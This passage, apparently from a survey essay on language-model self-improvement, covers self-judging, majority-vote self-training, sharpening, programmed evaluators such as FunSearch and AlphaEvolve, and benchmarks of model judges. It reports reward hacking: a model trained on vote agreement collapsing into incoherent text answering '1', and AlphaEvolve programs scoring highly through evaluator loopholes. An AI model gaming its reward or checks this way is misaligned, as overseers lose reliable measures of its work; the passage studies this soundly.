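The choice of experiments made a large difference. With the standard three updates, LM2LM used 200 real experiments, and its proposals reduced the small models' prediction error by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte of text. When the researchers gave the judge all 200 experiments at the start, with the extra ones chosen at random, the reduction was 0.0148. When they added results during training but picked the proposals at random instead of by rating, the reduction was 0.0108.

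The method depends on having a measurement, and a training experiment ends with one that GPT-6 Sol can't influence. For short stories, the closest equivalent would be to show readers the drafts that the judge currently rates highest and add the readers' opinions to the judge's prompt. This would need far fewer readers than labelling every draft, but they would have to read new drafts throughout training, because opinions about early drafts wouldn't reveal the faults that training encourages later.

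## When a model's own judgement is enough to improve it

In the last section, LM2LM needed real experiments to keep its judge accurate, and the self-rewarding model had learned to judge mostly from people. Other methods use only the model's own judgement. This looks circular, because the model is supposed to recognise a better answer than it managed to write.

### Recognising and producing

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, for reasons that depend on the task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic cases. A finished sudoku takes far less work to check than to solve. A person may fail to recall a name but still pick it out of a list. People can also judge writing they couldn't have produced, as with the short stories earlier.

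A model doesn't even need to recognise work beyond its ability. When it samples its tokens at random, some of its attempts at a prompt turn out better than others. It could improve by picking those out and learning to write them more often. The argument that this works has four premises:

1. The model's verdicts track the quality of its own outputs.
2. When it makes several attempts at the same prompt, its verdicts separate the better attempts from the worse ones.
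3. Training on the selected attempts raises the average quality of what it writes.
4. After that training, its verdicts can still separate its better attempts from its worse ones.

One round of improvement needs only the first three. Repeated improvement needs the last as well.

A judge can tell good answers from bad ones overall without distinguishing between attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly ten times and a hard question incorrectly ten times. A judge that accepts the first ten answers and rejects the other ten is perfectly accurate, but the model still can't learn to answer the hard question this way because it has no right answer to select.

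### Measuring the gain from selection

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the first two premises into a measurable quantity. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that model *f* writes. A second model *g*, which they call a verifier although it is a language model, scores each answer, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight. The weights change how likely each answer is:

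new P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × *w*(score)

The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting gain in average quality:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The simplest rule is a filter, which gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers 0. The reweighting compares only answers to the same prompt, so the gap is zero for the easy and hard questions above.

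Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 right and 12 wrong, so 80% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is 20 percentage points. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed ratio:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

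In this example, the odds that an accepted answer is right are 1.5 × 0.8/0.3 = 4, or a probability of 80%, up from 60:40, or 1.5, before judging. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the odds don't change, however strict the judge is.

Now suppose training succeeds completely, so that 80% of the model's new answers are right. A judge with the same acceptance rates would raise this to 91%. But the first filter removed most of the obvious errors, so those that remain are probably subtler. If the model now accepts 60% of its wrong answers, then out of every 100 answers it accepts 64 right ones and 12 wrong ones, and the next round reaches only about 84%.

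The gap can also shrink because less is left to improve. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In this example it falls from 50% (20/40) in the first round to about 21% (roughly 4/20) in the second, so the judging did become less useful.

To calculate *J*, researchers need a trusted measure of quality, which is probably why most of the evidence concerns questions with right answers.

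### Larger models gain more, on some tasks

Song and colleagues tested several families of models, before any instruction training, on 1,320 school maths problems from GSM8K. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. In one version of the test, the model judged an answer by writing a short justification and a score from 1 to 10, and a filter kept answers that scored at least 8. The table shows the results for the Qwen-1.5 family.

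| Weights | Right before filtering | Gap, in percentage points | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

(The researchers calculated the relative gap for each problem and then averaged, so it doesn't follow directly from the other two columns.)

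The smallest model could answer some problems but gained nothing from judging its answers. Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining computation. The trend is clear, although the 7-billion-parameter model is an exception. The trend may not apply to chat models, because instruction-trained versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 didn't show it.

The gains were small even for the largest model, and they depended on how the researchers asked for a verdict. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 1.7 points with written justifications, but fell by 5.6 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score and kept the top fifth of answers to each problem. Whether a model satisfies the first two premises can therefore depend on the prompt.

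A task can be easy to check in principle and still hard for a model to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% of them on an average attempt, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. The Qwen-2 models with 7 billion weights or fewer gained essentially nothing from filtering. The researchers suspect that the training data contained many examples of people checking maths but few of people checking sudoku, though they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

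### Recognising facts

Song and colleagues expected no gain on factual questions, because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a novel, for example, can't pick out the author's name either. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and filtering the answers by the models' own judgement changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

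This is compatible with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models could often predict whether their trivia answers were right. A model can do that by recognising which questions it is likely to answer correctly, as with the easy and hard questions above. The gap measures only whether it can choose between its answers to the same question.

Davidson and colleagues found that language models can recognise facts they cannot recall. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each. They regularly tested whether a model could name the cure, accept the right name and reject a wrong one. In every model, recognition developed before recall. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

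A similar pattern appeared in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%:

odds after = 1 × 0.80/0.12 ≈ 6.7

That condition matters because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it was already likely to produce. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could improve themselves by using their ability to recognise facts.

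They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the facts often enough to recall them as well as they could recognise them. That doesn't fit well with the fact that the models got most of the questions wrong. The difference between proposed answers and the model's own seems at least as likely an explanation. Song and colleagues also used only the probability of "Correct" for these questions, the method that had been less reliable in maths.

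Davidson and colleagues then changed the invented facts, for example by giving a disease a new cure, and trained the models on the new version. The models now named the new cure, but many still accepted the old one when asked about it. A judge that accepts both answers can't help a model choose between the current one and the outdated one.

### Training on the selected answers

After filtering, the model still has to learn to write the selected answers on the first attempt. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, each on the maths answers it had accepted. They then had the updated models write and judge new answers, and repeated the process.

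Accuracy rose, which supports the third premise. But for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, it rose by more than the gap in the first round. The researchers found that these models had also learned to give their final answer in the required format. Before this, the automatic marking had missed some right answers. Researchers who compared only accuracy before and after training would wrongly credit the gain from formatting to the model's judgement.

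The results supported the fourth premise much less. The gap shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for small and large models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, this took four rounds.

One likely cause is that the remaining errors were harder to spot, as in the worked example. Song and colleagues found another possible cause by measuring how often at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, then

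chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts. If training pushes it towards a wrong answer and its success rate falls to 0.1%, that chance falls to 3%. Accuracy on the problem has dropped by only about 10 percentage points, but later rounds have almost no right answers to select.

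This seems to have happened to the 7-billion model. Over successive rounds, it became more likely to find a right answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. The decline disappeared when the researchers selected answers using the correct solutions instead, so the loss came mainly from mistaken verdicts, not from repeated training itself.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also judge its answers by taking a vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each maths problem. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

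Majority voting can work even when most solutions are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. If 12 of 32 solutions arrive at the correct answer, 48, and the others give many different numbers, 48 wins the vote. But if the other 20 all misread the problem in the same way and arrive at 36, then 36 wins the vote, and training on that result rewards the misreading and moves the model away from the right answer.

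The researchers trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With each set, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. For two of the sets, voting worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. Some of the doubling may again come from learning the answer format, but that would help both methods, so it doesn't explain why their results were similar.

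On the third set, DAPO, which contains over 17,000 problems, mostly from competitions, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. This is a particularly clear case of reward hacking, because 32 identical answers always earn the maximum reward. The model also collapsed on the easier MATH problems when it trained for more than two passes through the set.

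Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** They checked the model on 1% of the DAPO problems, for which they used the correct answers, and stopped when its accuracy peaked.
- **Fixing the votes.** They took all the votes from the original model before training began. This worked about as well as updating the votes, and training stayed stable.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most often. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes, and it reached about the level of training with correct answers on the full set.

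The last two methods don't need correct answers, although the researchers needed them to check that the methods worked. The success of fixed votes suggests that the model learned mostly from judgements it could make at the start. Its later votes added little and eventually did harm.

### Making existing knowledge easier to use

That result fits an explanation by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They argue that self-training can't add information to a model, but can make the knowledge it already has easier to produce. They call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates the model's probability on the answers it is most certain about.

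A model writes one token at a time, so it can miss the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it starts an answer with "First" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. After "First", five continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. After "Since", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the model always picks the most likely next token, it starts with "First" and misses the most likely answer.

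Finding the likeliest complete answer can require an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues therefore used that probability as the model's verdict:

self-reward = log P(answer | prompt)

One experiment sampled 50 answers to each question from a model and kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than always choosing the most likely next token. Fine-tuning the models on the selected answers preserved some of the improvement without the need to sample 50 answers per question.

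Sharpening in this way works only if the model tends to be more certain of better answers and already produces good answers often enough for them to be selected. The second condition is called *coverage*. If a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 attempts.

The writing a model is most certain of may not be its best. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine models refined literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, but improved accuracy to the original less consistently. They moved the text towards what the refining model would have written anyway. For a short story, sharpening might similarly produce more of the endings the model already tends to write.

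Even if self-training adds no information, it might still take a model very far. The rules of chess determine perfect play, but AlphaZero still had to play a huge number of games to become good at chess. The information already in a language model might likewise imply many conclusions the model has never reached. Learning to solve easier problems could then make harder ones solvable, so answers that are too rare to select today might become common later. Shafayat and colleagues cite experiments in which small models progressed from easy problems to harder ones in addition, copying text and solving mazes. Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, reinforcement learning can get around the coverage condition if it is designed to explore unusual answers.

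AlphaZero's success at learning from self-play is a good reason to doubt that "no new information" means a low ceiling. But the rules of chess determined who had won each game, while a model that relies on its own verdicts has no such check. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, further rounds made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, the opposite of what we would expect if the comparison with AlphaZero held. Those experiments covered only a few rounds with models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't rule out better results from stronger models or from methods that explore more.

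### When the judge shares the mistake

As with self-critique, whatever led a model to make a confident mistake can also lead it to accept that mistake, and self-preference can make this more likely. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that flawed reflection can strengthen a model's false beliefs.

This can happen while accuracy is rising. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, 20% are careless slips, and 20% come from a misconception. The model accepts 90% of both the right answers and those based on the misconception, but only 10% of the slips. After each round, it learns to reproduce exactly the mix of answers it accepted.

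| | Right | Slips | Misconception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After one round | 73% | 3% | 24% |
| After two rounds | 75% | under 1% | 25% |

Accuracy rises by 13 points in the first round and by 2 in the second, then stops rising. The model has removed nearly all its slips but gives the answer based on the misconception more often than before. Further rounds can't help, because the model accepts that answer as readily as the right one.

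Asking a model to judge the same answer again is unlikely to correct its mistakes. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge each of their answers 64 times, and the larger models nearly always repeated their verdict. Combining different methods of judging can help somewhat. With the largest Qwen-2 model, no single method raised maths accuracy by more than 2.5 points, but keeping only answers that passed three different methods raised it by 3.65.

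A different model may not share the misconception. In the example, a judge that accepted only 30% of the answers based on it would raise accuracy to 87% in one round. Song and colleagues found that stronger judges produced larger gains for the same writing model. However, their experiment changed both the judge's ability and its weights, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of different weights. The gains also shrank as the writing model got stronger, and a weaker judge sometimes produced none. This is a problem for developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to use as a judge.

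Even a stronger judge can pass its mistakes on to a smaller model. When Song and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model to select answers for the 7-billion-parameter one, the smaller model still became less likely to find a right answer when given many attempts. On some questions, the judge had accepted wrong answers, and the smaller model settled on them.

Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past stock market prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Gemini was better overall, but GPT-5.4 was right in about 15% of the cases where the two disagreed and one of them was correct, so even a weaker model can catch some errors. Both models were over 90% accurate on the stock market questions, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have if their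 errors were independent. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than their separate accuracies suggest.

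## How much of the standard is still set by humans

The systems in the last section improved without human-defined fitness functions only in the sense that no person wrote the rule that turns an output into a number. People still chose the maths problems, wrote the prompts and used known answers to check whether the methods had worked.

### Where people come in

People influenced the result of Constitutional AI in several ways beyond the list of principles, although Bai and colleagues write that "the only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". People wrote the text from which the model first learned what harm looks like, judged which replies were helpful, and wrote the worked examples in the prompts. Crowdworkers wrote many of the requests meant to provoke harmful replies, which affected the kinds of harm the model learned about, and they also compared the finished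 models.

The researchers say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

People also set the standard in a commercial system that learns from its own mistakes. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model for a food-delivery business. The company writes the policies, such as when a customer should get a refund. A separate language model checks conversations for breaches of those policies and works out how to repair them. The customer-service model then trains on the repairs, and a person approves each new version before release.

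Over five rounds, the share of the model's conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share was 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the model was meant to replace. A language model also inspected the conversations for failures, so customers' ratings are a useful check. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

The table shows who writes, applies and checks the criterion in the main methods so far.

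| Method | Writes the criterion | Applies it | Checks the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written fitness function | A person | A program | People who look at the winners |
| Preference model | Nobody; people's choices imply it | A trained model | People who compare outputs |
| Constitutional AI, for harm | Researchers | A language model | Crowdworkers |
| QDAIF | Researchers, who also choose the axes | A language model | Readers |
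| Self-rewarding training | Researchers | The model in training | GPT-4 and the researchers |
| Majority voting | Researchers, who reward agreement | The model in training | A program with known answers |
| Rubric Armor | A language model, for each prompt | A language model | Answer pairs with a known winner |
| CARE | The company | A separate language model | Tests, customers and a person who approves releases |

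Models now do most of the work of applying the criterion, but much less of the writing. Even the model that writes rubrics follows instructions from researchers. Models also do some of the checking, but usually alongside people or known answers.

### Who supplies the standard

One view is that people still set the standard, but less directly. Someone still chooses the judge and its instructions, and leaving the instructions vague is also a choice. Bai and colleagues argue that developers of a general AI system can't avoid choosing principles to govern it, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". A written list may even strengthen human control, because people can read and change 16 principles but can't read tens of thousands of preference labels and summarise what they jointly reward.

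However, on a second view, the model supplies most of the standard, because someone can choose a standard without specifying much of it. The model had to apply those 16 principles to well over 100,000 comparisons. A short rule can settle any number of cases if it is exact, such as "prefer the shorter reply", but "prefer the less harmful reply" isn't exact. Suppose a worried parent asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a child. The rule doesn't settle whether a direct answer is more harmful than a refusal, so the model has to decide from what it learned in training.

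People also wrote most of the training text, so the model's contribution still has a human origin. But they wrote it for other purposes, and nobody decided how the model should weigh one author's idea of harm against another's. It is therefore hard to say that people defined this part of the standard, even though they influenced it.

A third view is that a system could eventually learn or evolve the standard itself. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) envisage a future in which people "only bootstrap the system", partly because human feedback may no longer show a model how to improve once it matches its supervisors. Their definition of self-improvement still allows outside verifiers and reward models, as long as the loop runs without people once started.

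Eureka, a system for training simulated robots, provides some support for this view. It uses a language model to write reward functions and revise them based on how well they worked. According to the review *Materials science in the era of large language models*, Eureka's functions outperformed those written by experts on a large majority of tasks. This shows that people needn't write the reward that a robot trains on. However, the system evaluated each function using simulations that tracked quantities such as how long the robot stayed upright, so it didn't define success itself.

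### Change the wording, then change the judge

An experiment could help decide between the first two views. Researchers would keep a set of outputs fixed, reword the criterion, and count how many verdicts change. They would then restore the original wording, use a different model as the judge, and count again. Rewording the criterion should change more verdicts if people control the standard through their instructions, while switching the judge should change more if the model supplies most of the standard.

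*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains data that can be used this way, although it was collected for a different purpose. Twelve language models judged whether 1,099 research proposals were methodologically sound, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject a proposal unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. The table shows the share of proposals the models approved, calculated from the published results.

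| Judge | Standard wording | Strict wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 0% |
| Average of all twelve | 84% | 29% |

The average approval rate fell by 55 percentage points, so the new wording changed at least 55% of the verdicts. Changing the judge mattered less under the standard wording. Two judges' approval rates differed by 13 points on average, so they disagreed on at least 13% of the proposals, and on at most 31% even if no two judges rejected the same proposal. Under the strict wording, two judges disagreed on between 26% and 57% of the proposals on average, a range too wide to show whether the wording or the judge mattered more.

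This favours the view that people have moved up a level, but the change in wording was drastic. A fairer experiment would also include paraphrases of the prompt, which shouldn't change any verdicts. The strict prompt also left much of the standard for the models to decide. Every model became stricter, but GPT-5.4 judged none of the proposals "clearly strong" enough to approve, while Llama 3.3 approved 70% of them.

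Agreement between judges can be misleading too. Most of the models were lenient under the standard wording, although it didn't ask them to be. This leniency may be a habit they share from similar training, but in this experiment it would be mistaken for evidence that the wording controls the verdict.

### Why some systems keep a programmed evaluator

Some of the best-known discoveries made with language models came from systems that don't use a model as the main judge. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an ordinary program scores the results.

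One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 1, the largest cap set has two members, because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. For *n* = 8, there are 6,561 lists to choose from, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, larger than any known before.

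The language model wrote only a function that gives each list a priority. The researchers' program then repeatedly added the highest-priority list that didn't break the rule to the set, until no more would fit. The size of the set was the score.

Such a set is extremely hard to find but easy to check. The 512 lists form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair exactly one other list would complete a forbidden triple. A computer only has to confirm that none of these completing lists is in the set.

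The results took around a million samples from the language model. Suppose a judge had estimated the size of each program's set by reading the program, and had wrongly reported a record for one program in 10,000. The search would then have built new programs from about 100 false records. An error rate that would be excellent for marking essays could therefore ruin a search for something extremely rare.

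AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files of code and optimise several scores at once. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write that people define "What?" and the system works out "How?". They applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

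In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The user typically provides the evaluator, which they call the "fitness function". Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, but the choice of evaluator significantly affected the results. Like earlier searches, AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't rise smoothly towards a solution.

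A programmed evaluator gives people a strong reason to believe a result without trusting the model that proposed it. However, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that such systems can work only on problems for which an evaluator exists. AlphaEvolve, for example, can't run a search that needs someone to carry out each experiment by hand.

The evaluator can also have loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes got high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. Mathematicians who used the system warn in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) that it "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", the fixed code that runs and scores each candidate. They tested candidates on a finite list of cases, so even a perfect score would not have proved that a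 candidate always worked.

For one problem studied by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in a form that a proof checker could verify. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* gives two ways to establish that such a result is correct: a computer confirms it, or an expert certifies it.

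Training on checkable answers, as DeepSeek did for reasoning tasks, involves a similar trade-off. When a program compares only final answers, a confident explanation can't raise the score, but faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still gets full marks.

Developers can also combine programmed evaluators with language-model judges. Users of AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to put in code, such as a program's simplicity. The programmed evaluator still measures how well the program works, so a high grade from the judge can't make a broken program look correct.

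### Ranking the signals

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank improvement signals from most to least reliable: formal verifiers, such as proof checkers; the results of running something, such as a test suite; trained or prompted judges; and signals from within the model, such as its confidence or its agreement with itself. The less reliable signals cover more tasks, since a model can express confidence about anything but few things have a formal proof.

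Chen and colleagues observe that systems with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement. They call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". Their caution is justified because tasks with proof checkers differ from tasks such as story writing in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the signal.

Experiments that use several signals on the same task are more informative. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, majority voting could match training on correct answers at first but later collapse. The collapse fits the ordering, but the early match shows that a signal from the bottom of the list can be good enough for a while. The quality of the evaluator also matters, since training exploited one judge, GPT-4o-mini, much more than another, GPT-OSS-120B.

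The ordering also assumes that someone has already chosen the right target. Even a proof checker can't show whether a theorem was worth proving.

### Systems that change their own criterion

Chen and colleagues count at least five lines of work in 2026 in which the evaluator improves along with the system it evaluates. Some research agents revise their own rubrics. In the Red Queen framework, the criterion evolves alongside the candidates.

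Improving an evaluator can mean measuring outputs more accurately against the same standard, as when someone replaces a thermostat's faulty thermometer but leaves it set to 70°F. It can also mean changing the standard, as when someone resets the thermostat to 60°F. Many systems described as improving their evaluators only improve the measurement.

A-Evolve-Training ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help, choosing the data, starting the training runs and deciding which changes to keep. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while performance on an external leaderboard stayed the same. It then began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. The system finished eighth of roughly 4,000 entries, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human submission. Its correction is evidence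 that a system can fix a misleading measure, but it depended on a leaderboard that people had provided.

Without such a check, a changing evaluator's scores can rise even when the outputs haven't improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same. The paper also examines 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the system on tasks that weren't used to select the changes, and only 22% evaluated two or more repeat runs of the whole loop.

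### Better by which standard?

Suppose a system writes short stories under the criterion that the ending should follow from what came before. After a thousand stories, it adopts a new criterion, that the ending should change how the reader understands what came before. Its average score falls from 8 to 6 under the old criterion and rises from 5 to 9 under the new one. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the system has improved.

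Judging every change by the old criterion protects a system against drift, but the system can then never approve a correction to that criterion if the correction lowers its score by it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has this limitation.

The system has improved by the new criterion, but that is nearly guaranteed because it trained on that criterion. If it later switched back, its scores under the old criterion would rise again, so it could alternate between the two forever and each switch would count as an improvement.

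A third standard could settle the matter, such as whether readers who don't know about the switch prefer the later stories. If they do, the old criterion was probably an imperfect stand-in for what readers enjoy, and the change corrected a mistake. But this makes readers' enjoyment the real criterion, which would itself need defending, since someone might reasonably object that good stories are sometimes unpleasant to read.

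If no further standard applies to both versions, the system has changed its aim, and there may be no fact about whether it improved. A person whose taste changes can face the same problem. But people usually have a third standard in mind, even if they can't state it until they see a result that violates it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* similarly observes that the details of scientific experiments often become clear only once the first results arrive.

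Jiang and colleagues handle changing criteria in CARE by recording which policy applied to each conversation. If the company shortens its refund period in June, CARE still judges a conversation from May by May's policy, while new versions of the model must pass a test based on the latest policy. CARE always judges compliance with the policy in force, and the company decides whether the shorter refund period is an improvement.

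### Which questions are worth pursuing

Chen and colleagues describe a failure they call *frame lock-in*, in which a system with an accurate evaluator keeps improving towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. The scores can't reveal this because they only measure progress towards that goal, so someone has to ask whether the goal is still the right one.

SoundnessBench measures one part of this task, judging whether a proposed study could answer its question. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference. They kept papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed about soundness, and left out those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. This gave 641 proposals labelled sound and 458 unsound.

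Under the standard prompt, the twelve models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. The strict prompt reduced these figures to 36.2% and 19.9%. When sound and unsound proposals are weighted equally, average accuracy was about 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing. The strict prompt therefore made the models approve fewer unsound proposals and reject more sound ones, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. The highest accuracy was about 70%, reached by GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt and Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict one.

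The reviewers had read the full papers, so their scores may reflect results that the models couldn't see. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound, compared with 65.3% of those that the reviewers' labels marked as unsound among the same 327.

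The published figures imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers' labels on about 260 of the 327 proposals. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. The study doesn't show how well another expert would have done on the same task, and it covers only machine learning.

The models' leniency probably didn't come from recognising papers in their training data, since they were just as lenient with papers submitted after that data was collected. They also don't seem to have been ignoring the experiments. When the researchers gave 100 sound proposals experiments that plainly didn't test the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble detecting subtler flaws.

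SoundnessBench leaves much of the choice of research direction untested, because a plan to study a trivial question can still be sound. Ho and colleagues exclude novelty and eventual impact from their definition of soundness, and Chen and colleagues distinguish evaluating a proposed direction from coming up with one or noticing that an old one should be dropped. Some benchmarks use later citations to measure whether an idea was worth pursuing, but this measure misses good questions that nobody pursued.
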